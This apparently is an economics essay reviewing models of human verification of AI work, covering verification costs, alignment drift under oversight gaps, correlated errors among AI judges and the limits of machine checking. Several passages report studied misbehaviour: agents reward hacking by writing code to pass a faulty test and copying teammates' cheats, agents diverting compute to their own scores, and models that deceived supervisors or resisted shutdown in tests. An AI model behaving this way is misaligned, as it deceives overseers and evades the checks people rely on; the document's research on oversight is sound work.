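Catalini and colleagues still expect people to set the intent behind machine work. This seems inconsistent with their objection unless setting intent is partly a right. A homeowner can choose the colour of the kitchen even if a designer has better taste, and voters can choose a government without proving they have good judgement.

The right to decide matters most when aims conflict. In the models of Agrawal and colleagues, every success has a single value, so there is no conflict to settle. In a hospital, by contrast, patients may want shorter waits, staff may want a lighter workload and taxpayers may want lower costs. An AI system might predict what each group wants better than any manager could, but it would still have no authority to decide how much each group's wishes should count.

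People can keep the right to direct machines after losing any advantage in ability, but the right need not earn them a wage. Customers tell a builder what they want and pay the builder for the work. Shareholders vote on how a company is run and receive dividends whether or not they vote wisely. Directing the work gets people an outcome closer to their wishes, and any income comes from what they own.

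A right to decide becomes a job when a law or an organisation provides pay for exercising it, as with the judges in Korinek and Suh's example. If the minimum in Farach's model reflects accountability, a manager could be needed to approve decisions that a machine makes just as well. The manager's pay would depend on who else could legally give the approval. Suppose the 100 agents in the earlier example needed a human approver who added nothing to their work, so output stayed at 80. If any adult could do the job and people were willing to do it for 5, the approver would earn 5, and customers or the owners of compute would pay it. If only a few licensed people could do it, they could charge much more without being any better at choosing.

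## Human checking as the limit on useful output

The approver in the last example contributed only a signature. Catalini and colleagues think most human checking will be worth far more than that, and that a shortage of it will limit how much machine output is useful.

### What it costs to check a task

Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking task *i* as

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the wage, S is the checker's experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the true quality of the output shows itself. A programming error can show up within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile. A venture capitalist may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. With a wage of 1 and an experience of 2, a task with a latency of 2 costs 1 to check, and a task with a latency of 10 costs 5. Doubling the checker's experience halves both costs, on the reasoning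 that an expert can foresee problems that other people only discover by waiting.

Catalini and colleagues charge a wage for the whole latency, which may be ten years for a business plan, although reading the plan takes far less time. They justify this by saying that the checker remains answerable for the result until the outcome is known. The formula therefore combines the cost of the hours spent checking with the price of bearing the risk. A firm could buy these separately, for instance from a reviewer and an insurer.

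Experts check faster but are paid more, so experience does not always make checking cheaper. Someone with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time, but if that person earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. The paper calls this a "verification cost disease". Taken literally, the formula would then make the least experienced checker available the best choice, because it includes how quickly people check but not how many faults they miss.

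The *verification budget*, B, is the most a deployer will pay to check a task's output. Checking a task is affordable if c_H is below B. The budget depends partly on who pays if the output is bad.

### Four kinds of task

Combining the verification budget with the earlier condition for automation, that i/K is below the wage, gives four zones.

| Zone, as the paper names it | Cheap to automate | Cheap to check | Example |
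|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Drawing an illustration for a leaflet |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a large program that passes its tests but may hide a security flaw |
| Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-ups to fund |

According to Murray, companies have so far adopted AI mostly where people can check the output quickly, such as for summaries, images and code. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence, because text, images and code are also where developers had the most training data.

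For example, if the wage and the budget are both 1, the latency of task i is 4i and the checker's experience is 2, then checking task i costs 2i. People can therefore afford to check every task below i = 0.5, which is half of all tasks. More compute does not change this share.

| Compute (K) | Automated and checkable | Automated, too costly to check | Done by people, checkable | Done by people, too costly to check |
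|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Growth in compute is harmless up to K = 0.5. After that, every newly automated task is one that nobody can afford to check.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the cost of human verification as a stubborn plateau, limited by biology and time. The formula allows for more change. Raising experience from 2 to 3, or the budget from 1 to 1.5, would bring 75 per cent of tasks within the checking budget. Halving the latency, for example through better monitoring, would bring all of them within it.

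Higher wages increase the share of tasks that machines do unchecked, because they encourage automation and raise the cost of checking. If K is 0.6 and the wage rises by 20 per cent, machines do 72 per cent of tasks instead of 60, and people can afford to check only 42 per cent instead of 50. The unchecked share triples, from 10 to 30 per cent of all tasks.

### The verifiable share and the measurability gap

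The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that are cheap enough both for machines to do and for people to check. It is 30 per cent in the first row of the table and 50 per cent in the other two. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks cheap enough for machines to do minus the share cheap enough for people to check. It is minus 20 per cent at K = 0.3, 10 per cent at K = 0.6 and 50 per cent at K = 1.2.

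When the gap is positive in this example, it equals the unchecked part of the economy, but only because the tasks that are easiest to automate are also the easiest to check. If the checking order were reversed, with a latency of 4(1 − i), machines at K = 0.6 would still do the 60 per cent of tasks that are easiest to automate, but people could check only the half that are hardest to automate. The two groups overlap by 10 per cent of tasks, so half of all tasks would run unchecked, although the gap would still be 10 per cent. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the unchecked tasks rather than the gap, but they use the gap in their equation for how agents' behaviour changes over time because, they argue, the two move together when automation grows faster than checking.

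The verifiable share also has two meanings in the paper. Catalini and colleagues define it as a share of all tasks, but they treat it as a share of the work agents do when they calculate the harm from unchecked work. The two shares are equal only when machines do every task. With K at 0.6, the verifiable share is 50 per cent of all tasks and 83 per cent of the agents' work. With K at 0.3, it is 30 per cent of all tasks and 100 per cent of the agents' work, so using the first definition in the harm calculation would count 70 per cent of that work as unchecked even though people can check all of it.

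### What unchecked output costs

Catalini and colleagues measure *alignment*, or how closely agents do what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost of unchecked output is

cost = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × number of agents

With 1,000 agents, half of their work unchecked and an alignment of 0.8, this comes to 100, as if 100 agents were using electricity, chips and customers' time for nothing. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" because the bad output looks like good output until the feedback latency has passed. Its examples include a tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, and a trading program that earns steady returns while building up a hidden risk of ruin.

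The paper subtracts the number of misdirected agents from the goods that people could otherwise consume or invest. Since output consists of goods, this implicitly treats each misdirected agent as wasting exactly one unit of output.

A more important assumption in the paper's production function is that only checked agents add to output, so an agent that does exactly what people want contributes nothing if nobody checks it. This exaggerates the value of checking, since people rely every day on things that nobody has inspected.

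If unchecked work counted in proportion to its alignment, the 1,000 agents in the example would do the useful work of 900 instead of 500. Checking the other half of their output would then add the work of 100 agents, rather than the 500 implied by the paper's equation, and this gain would shrink as agents became better aligned. Checking would remain essential only where a rare failure could do far more harm than a normal success does good, but the equation doesn't account for the size of failures.

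### Alignment as upkeep

In this model developers can't align an agent once and leave it. Alignment drifts downwards while machines work beyond what people can check, and human oversight pulls it back up. The two forces balance at

steady alignment = T / (T + η × gap)

where T is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, and η is how readily agents drift from what people want. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.5, an oversight time of 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.17, and an oversight time of 0.5 gives 0.5. With 1,000 agents and half of their work unchecked, the cost falls from 417 to 250. Five times as much oversight therefore removes only two fifths of the waste.

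In this example, alignment would reach only 0.67 out of 1 even if people spent all their time on oversight. If agents drifted a tenth as readily, people could reach the same level by spending a tenth of their time on oversight. So research on better-behaved models could be worth more than a large increase in checking. Catalini and colleagues recommend both, and suggest designing agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify what they are doing.

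The formula also implies that, without oversight, alignment falls to zero whenever there is a gap. This is hard to accept as a general law. A trained model does not change by itself, so drift would have to come from new models, further training or unfamiliar circumstances, and its speed would depend on what developers do. The paper cites models that deceived their supervisors or resisted shutdown in tests. These examples show that models can be misaligned, but they don't measure how alignment changes as the gap grows.

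### Hollow and augmented economies

Catalini and colleagues describe two end states. In the *hollow economy*, measured output booms while the part of it that people value shrinks, because firms fill the economy with agents that pass tests without doing what the tests were meant to ensure. In the *augmented economy*, the capacity for checking grows along with the number of agents. This would require better tools for monitoring agents, simulated practice for human experts, and rules that make firms pay for failures. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini describes the augmented economy as essentially a project to build verification infrastructure. He expects it to eventually involve brain-computer interfaces, so that people can keep up with the systems they supervise.

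The dividing line between the two depends on what one more agent adds. If a further unit of checked machine work is worth v, and s is the checked share of deployed work, then

net gain from one more agent = v × s − (1 − alignment) × (1 − s)

With half of the work checked and v at 0.4, an extra agent does more harm than good if alignment is below 0.6. If v falls to 0.2, the break-even alignment rises to 0.8, so agents with alignment between 0.6 and 0.8 become a net loss even though they behave no worse than before. Each extra agent also adds less as the number of agents grows. A firm that doesn't bear the cost of failures will keep adding agents even when they do more harm than good.

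In the paper's equations, alignment has only one resting point for a given amount of oversight and a given gap, and that point moves smoothly as either changes. The equations therefore do not show that an economy must end up in one of two states. The paper's account of two separate outcomes rests on extensions it describes but does not fully model.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, derives two such outcomes from a model in which wages and prices respond to what agents do. In the model, a firm hands its compute to an agent that values both the firm's profit and a score of its own, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent therefore diverts some of the compute from useful work to raising that score.

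Markets partly limit this diversion. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that values profit a reason to return to it. Suppose output is proportional to labour to the power 0.5 and useful AI work to the power 0.3. If useful AI work halves, the return on an extra unit of it rises by 32 per cent if wages stay the same, and by 62 per cent once wages have adjusted. Catalini and colleagues take wages as given, so their model leaves out the effect of falling wages.

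Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce every firm's profits but not the agents' scores. That risk makes useful work less attractive to agents, so they divert more. If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values of the economic model's parameters, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the AI models were estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves and nobody had measured it.

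In Pinter's model, spending more on checking does not necessarily make people better off. If every firm checks more and keeps the same amount of AI, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents regain some of their incentive to divert. But people can gain if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to checking. A recommendation to invest in checking is therefore incomplete unless it includes what firms should spend less on.

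### What the model implies for pay

The paper's production function has two layers:

Y = A × K^φ × E^(1−φ)

E = N^(1−α) × M^α

Y is output, A is knowledge and K is now general capital. E is effective labour, which combines N, the human capacity for steering and checking, with M, the capacity for measurable work. People and checked agents both add to M, so they compete in measurable work, but only people add to N.

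The results below are derived from these equations, assuming every input earns its marginal product. Because both layers are Cobb-Douglas functions, steering and checking receive a fixed share of output, (1 − φ)(1 − α). If φ is a third and α is 0.7, that share is 20 per cent, however many agents there are. Owners of general capital receive another 33 per cent, and the remaining 47 per cent goes to measurable work, where agents gradually displace people.

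As measurable work pays less, people have a reason to move into steering and checking. The next table assumes that anyone can make this move, and that general capital and experience stay the same. It shows machine work relative to the total time people work, and output and wages start at 100.

| Checked machine work | Human time spent steering and checking | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
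| 0 | 30% | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 159 | 79 | 33% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 223 | 67 | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 440 | 132 | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 1,289 | 387 | 20% |

Wages fall by a third while people are leaving measurable work. Once everyone steers or checks machine work, adding more agents makes each hour of human time more valuable, and wages recover when machines do about 5.5 times as much work as people. Labour's share stops falling at 20 per cent, whereas in Restrepo's model it would keep falling towards zero.

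The outcome is very different if people cannot change jobs. Suppose 30 per cent of them always steer and check, and the other 70 per cent always do measurable work. By the last row of the table, pay for steering and checking would be about ten times its starting level, and pay for measurable work would have fallen by 93 per cent. Catalini and colleagues expect such a split because they think only people with deep experience can check well. The same equations can therefore produce rising wages for everybody or only for a minority, depending on how people become able to check.

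Employment data do not yet show AI pushing people from producing work to checking it. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, by how much each task involves producing something rather than judging it. White-collar occupations that consist mostly of producing grew more slowly than others in every period since 2012. This pattern predates generative AI, did not change after 2022, and mostly reflects differences between broad families of occupations.

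### If checking and machine work are not Cobb-Douglas

The constant 20 per cent follows from an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between N and M. Catalini and colleagues chose this value because it is easy to work with and still makes checking more valuable as machine work becomes abundant. The table below shows the results for other values. In it, N and M both start at 1, and M then grows 100-fold while N and general capital stay the same.

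| Elasticity between checking and machine work | Output, as a multiple | Share of output for steering and checking | Pay for an hour of it, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 65% | 7.2 |
| 1 (the paper's choice) | 8.6 | 20% | 8.6 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 3% | 1.9 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, nearly all the combined earnings of labour and agents go to checking. If it is above 1, checking's share shrinks towards zero as agents multiply, although checkers still earn more than they did at the start. Yango found the same dividing line for labour and AI in general.

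The elasticity is unknown. Estimates for ordinary capital are a poor guide to AI, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, acknowledges this limitation too. Even an estimate for AI and labour would not be enough, because the effect on checkers depends on how well more machine work can make up for less checking. If a hospital has ten times as many machine diagnoses and the same number of doctors to review them, it may be better off, or it may only become more confused about which diagnoses are right.

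### How much checking slows growth

Catalini and colleagues assume that compute is a fixed part of general capital and that the number of agents is proportional to compute. If the verifiable share and people's capacity for checking stay constant, output is then eventually proportional to

K^φ × K^((1−φ)α) = K^0.8

for the same values of φ and α. Ten times as much capital gives 6.3 times as much output, and a thousand times as much gives about 250 times. The need for human checking produces diminishing returns, but it sets no ceiling.

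The claims made in prose are stronger than this. Murray writes that the difficulty of verification will "put a cap" on how fully the economy can benefit from AGI. Catalini and colleagues call verification the ultimate weak link and argue that even 1 per cent of essential human oversight would prevent explosive growth. But weak links of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe require an elasticity below 1. The word "cap" is accurate for the first row of the last table, where adding agents alone can never raise output more than 2.2-fold, but the paper's own equations do not contain that cap.

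If investment is a constant fraction of output and knowledge improves by 1 per cent a year, an economy without agents grows by 1.5 per cent a year in the long run. An economy with agents grows by 5 per cent, even though people still do all the steering and checking. Wages with agents also grow by 5 per cent, because the labour share is constant.

The waste from unchecked output does not change this long-run growth rate, provided it takes a constant fraction of capital each year, but it can greatly reduce the level of output. Suppose firms normally have to invest 10 per cent of the value of their capital each year to replace worn-out equipment and keep up with growth, and unchecked agents waste another 5 per cent. If firms invest the same fraction of output as before, long-run output is about 80 per cent lower than it would have been without the waste. The loss is this large because less capital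 also means fewer agents, which reduces output and leaves still less to invest. In an economy without agents, the same waste would lower output by only about 18 per cent. This potential loss supports the warning about a hollow economy better than the claim of a cap does.

### When checkers run out of time

Catalini and colleagues call the problem human verification *bandwidth*, which suggests a queue of outputs waiting for a limited number of people. Their core equations don't include such a queue. Each task is either affordable to check or not, regardless of how many agents there are. Time spent on checking raises output, but no equation requires the checks to fit into the hours available. They say in their discussion that people will have to check samples as agents multiply, but they don't build this into the model.

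Gan does build it in:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

The share of outputs that gets checked depends on the number of outputs, the capacity of human checkers, the capacity each output takes up, and the part of the checking that machines can do by a fixed procedure. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs then doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%. If machines can do all of the checking, the share does not fall.

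This formula produces a cap when m is zero, because people then check the same number of outputs however many the machines produce. Catalini and colleagues classify mechanical checks as ordinary machine work, so zero is the right value for verification as they define it. The cap lasts until people check faster or more people check. Gan's formula also treats all outputs alike, but a checker who knows where faults are likely can catch most of them by looking at a small part of the work.

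Pressure on checkers may also lower the quality of checking instead of the amount. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has kept about four reviews per paper since 2021, even as submissions rose. Gan finds that the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers report less confidence in them, a decline that a count of checked papers would not show.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about scientific journals: making papers easier to produce can eventually reduce the amount of verified knowledge. In its model, an editor can see how ambitious a submission is but not how good the researcher is. Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, especially for weaker researchers, so the editor could partly judge a researcher's quality by the ambition of the submission. AI makes ambitious work easier to imitate.

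The editor can respond by demanding still more ambitious work from the better researchers, but broader papers take longer to review. Otherwise, the editor has to treat strong and weak submissions more alike, which shifts reviewers' attention towards weaker papers. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to establish something worth knowing, so they offer less time as they achieve less with it, which increases the loss.

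Beyond some level of technology, both verified knowledge and reviewers' time therefore stop rising and can fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Total economic benefit may still increase, because research is cheaper to produce. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it.

Achim's evidence is consistent with this account but does not establish it. He cites research finding that polished writing is now associated with a lower chance of publication for papers written with AI help, but a higher chance for other papers. Elsevier, a large publisher, received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one major submission system, reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly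 the same period, so the number accepted probably did not fall. Reviewers' reluctance also predates generative AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015.

Achim's result applies less to most companies than to journals, because most companies pay their checkers, know who produced the work, and can often stop using a source that fails too often. It is more likely to matter where strangers submit work and volunteers check it, as with open-source software. Achim finds that even journals could, in some cases, separate strong work from weak again by charging higher submission fees for more ambitious papers.

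### What the model leaves open

Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the growth of compute and the verification budget as given. In practice, each would respond to the others. If checkers became scarce, their wages would rise, which would make checking more expensive but also lead more people to train for the job. If unchecked failures became common, customers would insist on more checking and budgets would rise. Catalini and colleagues recognise some of these links and sketch how budgets and experts' wages might adjust, but they leave the full treatment to a later version of the paper.

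The paper also does not estimate the model's parameters. It gives no measured value for the speed of drift, η, or for the unit of time in which drift operates, so the steady alignment of 0.17 in the earlier example could as easily be 0.02 or 0.9. Nor does it measure the penalty that represents the cost of letting one AI system check another, which it assumes is much larger than 1. Clark's suspicion that some of the theory is for show is hard to test, but anyone can check that the paper gives the verifiable share two meanings and that its units do not match.

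If compute could also do the steering and checking, as Restrepo assumes, it would add to N as well as M. Output would then rise in proportion to capital, and labour's share would go to zero.

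## What checking costs, and whether machines can do it

Whether machines can do both the work and the checking is partly a question of fact. Human checking will keep its value only where it catches faults that machines miss, at a price somebody will pay.

### How long people take to check

Radiology allows a direct comparison between doing a task and checking a machine's attempt at it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses records of 33 clinicians who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI system's findings, at least two weeks apart. It analyses the figures for one clinician and 38 cases, counting a diagnosis as correct only if it agrees with expert opinion on all 14 conditions.

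| | Correct cases out of 38 | Time per case (clinician alone = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 17 | 100 |
| AI alone | 14 | Close to 0 |
| Clinician with AI | 15 | 68 |

With the AI, the clinician made 30 per cent more correct diagnoses per hour but got a smaller share of cases right. That drop in accuracy was only two cases in 38, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues infer that checking alone took 62 per cent as long as a diagnosis from scratch. Even a free machine diagnosis could therefore save this clinician at most 38 per cent of the time a diagnosis takes.

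They also infer that the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. This assumes the clinician never overruled the AI when it was right. A clinician who corrected three of the AI's wrong diagnoses but changed two right ones to wrong ones would reach the same total of 15.

In science, the volume of new papers is putting pressure on the people who check them. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators screen what arrives. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers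 a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, however much science people are doing. That is close to what Catalini and colleagues predict for the whole economy. But arXiv's moderators are unpaid, and they screen papers but do not referee them. A shortage of their time leads to a cap on submissions, whereas a shortage of paid checkers would probably also raise pay.

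### Who decides whether to check

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm checks whatever it can afford to check. In practice, the decision often falls to the employee using the AI. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to the AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task after finding an error. If the AI costs nothing to run, handing over unchecked is better for the worker than doing the task when

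(worker's success rate − AI's success rate) × worker's stake < effort saved

The stake is how much the difference between success and failure matters to the worker personally, for example through a bonus or a reprimand.

A better AI can make the results worse. Suppose a worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time, has a stake of 14 and would save 1 unit of effort by handing the task to the AI (the paper's illustrative values). Suppose also that the worker cannot spot any of the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the worker's average loss from handing over is 1.4, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, the loss falls to 0.7 and the worker hands everything over. The success rate then drops from 75 to 70 per cent.

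The employer has more at stake (26) and bears only part of the cost of effort, so it would be better off without the AI unless the AI succeeded at least about 74 per cent of the time. If the employer instead raised the worker's stake above 20, the worker would go back to doing the task.

Skill at checking changes the result. In the model, more skill and more effort both raise the chance of catching an error, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The next table assumes an AI that succeeds 65 per cent of the time and workers who would each need 2 units of effort to do the task alone. Each worker alone would succeed 75 per cent of the time and be worth 6.9 to the employer.

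| Checking skill | Share of AI errors caught | Success rate | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% (does not check) | 65% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 67% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 76% | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 59% | 80% | 8.6 |

All four workers use the AI because it saves them effort, but only the two better checkers produce better work than they did alone. All four are equally good at the task, so the differences come entirely from checking.

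Workers can also change their behaviour abruptly. Someone who needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task ignores this AI until their checking skill reaches about 0.35, then hands it every task and puts considerable effort into checking. At that point the success rate falls from 75 to 74 per cent, so training in checking can slightly lower quality before raising it.

The workers in these examples know exactly how good the AI is, but people who overrate it hand over more and check less. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. They also cite evidence that people scrutinize its output less under time pressure or mental load. If these findings are typical, people check AI least on the tasks where it is most likely to make errors.

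The thresholds depend on illustrative numbers, and Huang and colleagues do not present the clinician's case as a test of the model. Still, the basic conflict of interest is plausible wherever the worker bears the effort of checking and the employer bears most of the loss. More checkers would not remove this conflict, but rewarding people for checking can help, as long as the employer can see whether they did it.

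### Where checking is far cheaper than doing

Mathematics has some of the cheapest checks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If any step doesn't, the program rejects the proof. Readers don't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unproven from 1859 until November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that a Lean proof made with Anthropic's Claude was announced that month. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent a year working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They released Lean-verified proofs of related results, according to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma,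 2024), a forum thread that continues into 2026.

Finding such a proof can take a year's work, but a computer can check it in a small fraction of that time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For a famous conjecture, they need to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. Lean is also unlikely to repeat an AI's mistakes, because it applies fixed rules and isn't trained on the AI's data.

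Software tests are cheap too, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. A payroll program can give the right answer in 50 known cases and still underpay an employee who changes jobs on 29 February. A company can also formally prove that some software is correct, but first somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do, which for payroll may mean formalising the tax code.

### Where checking costs more than doing

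An AI can draft a plan for entering a foreign market in minutes. To check it, a company has to find out whether the customers exist, how rivals would respond and whether the regulator would agree. Even then, the only conclusive test is to enter the market, and if the company rejects the plan, it will never learn how the plan would have turned out.

Long-term safety research has the same problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that it often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet. Detecting deception is also difficult, because researchers have to establish what a model believes and intends. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable AI systems on high-stakes tasks, and it is particularly concerned about AI that helps with AI research.

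AI can also make checking harder by making polish a less reliable sign of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with papers that people in the same fields later published. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success, so a reviewer who judges by polish will overrate the AI's work.

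Baig and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of this judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one proposal scored clearly higher. Other researchers' scores also ranked that proposal higher an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose it 60 per cent of the time.

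With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgement does not seem to come automatically with general ability.

The human figures are less impressive than they look. Researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion when they felt confident, and to 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a wide gap in scores. Experts, too, may be poor checkers of the closer pairs, which the benchmark leaves out.

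A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* argues that neither people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimates that people spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and says Fable 5 used very little text for reasoning and could not search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores, so the test doesn't show that people will stay ahead.

### When the checker has the same blind spots as the worker

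Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two tend to miss the same things. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 per cent of its outputs. A checker with unrelated weaknesses might miss 10 per cent of those errors, leaving errors in 1 per cent of outputs. A checker that shares the AI's weaknesses might miss 60 per cent, leaving errors in 6 per cent of outputs.

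Additional checkers increase the difference. In the last column of this table, each checker catches 90 per cent of ordinary errors, but no machine catches the errors in a common blind spot, which affect 5.6 per cent of outputs.

| Machine checkers | Errors left, independent checkers | Errors left, common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.6% |

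A person who missed 20 per cent of all errors would be worse at catching ordinary errors than any of these machines. But if that person's mistakes were unrelated to the machines', adding the person after one machine checker would cut the remaining errors from 6 to 1.2 per cent. People can therefore be worth paying as checkers even when machines are better on average.

Several studies have measured how far AI judges' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine. A standard formula converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

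effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the nine are worth about 2.2. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise these values above 1/ρ, which is 4.8 for the first group and 2.6 for the second.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Some of the 51 may have had wrong reference answers, which would make the judges' mistakes look more alike than they are.

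These correlations are lower than the 60 per cent example requires. If an AI and its checker each err 10 per cent of the time, errors get through in 2.9 per cent of cases when the correlation is 0.21 and in 4.5 per cent when it is 0.39. The most closely correlated pair of the nine judges, at 0.60, would let errors through in 6.4 per cent of cases. These results suggest that a typical machine check removes between half and three quarters of errors, while an independent check would remove nine tenths.

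The studies compare judges with one another rather than comparing a worker with its checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the second comparison. When a model judged other models' answers, it tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

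Better models do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly related among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, ignoring this overlap made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence did not support this.

### How cheating spreads after a checker rejects it

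Errors can also spread from one AI worker to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

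Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated too, although nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed.

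The machine checker was excellent at catching this fault, so the remaining problem was what happened after the check. A firm could keep rejected work out of the shared record, or have the checker warn other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record: 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

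Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent compared with 32 per cent). The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but no agent cheated on the second problem.

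The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may change with the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is still unknown how often such outbreaks start in real companies.

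When agents copy one another's mistakes, yesterday's error rate may be a poor guide to today's for anyone who checks samples. A single bad example can raise the rate from a few per cent to most of the output, whereas the rate changes slowly when agents make mistakes independently.

### What could make machine checkers better

An obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to use different kinds of checker. A proof assistant or a physical measurement differs from a language model much more than another language model does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a smaller change by comparing language models with decision models, which are cheaper, faster AI systems. The two kinds of judge still tended to make the same mistakes, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. The results don't establish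 whether the cause is shared training, instructions that both kinds of judge read too literally, or disagreement among the people who supplied the reference answers.

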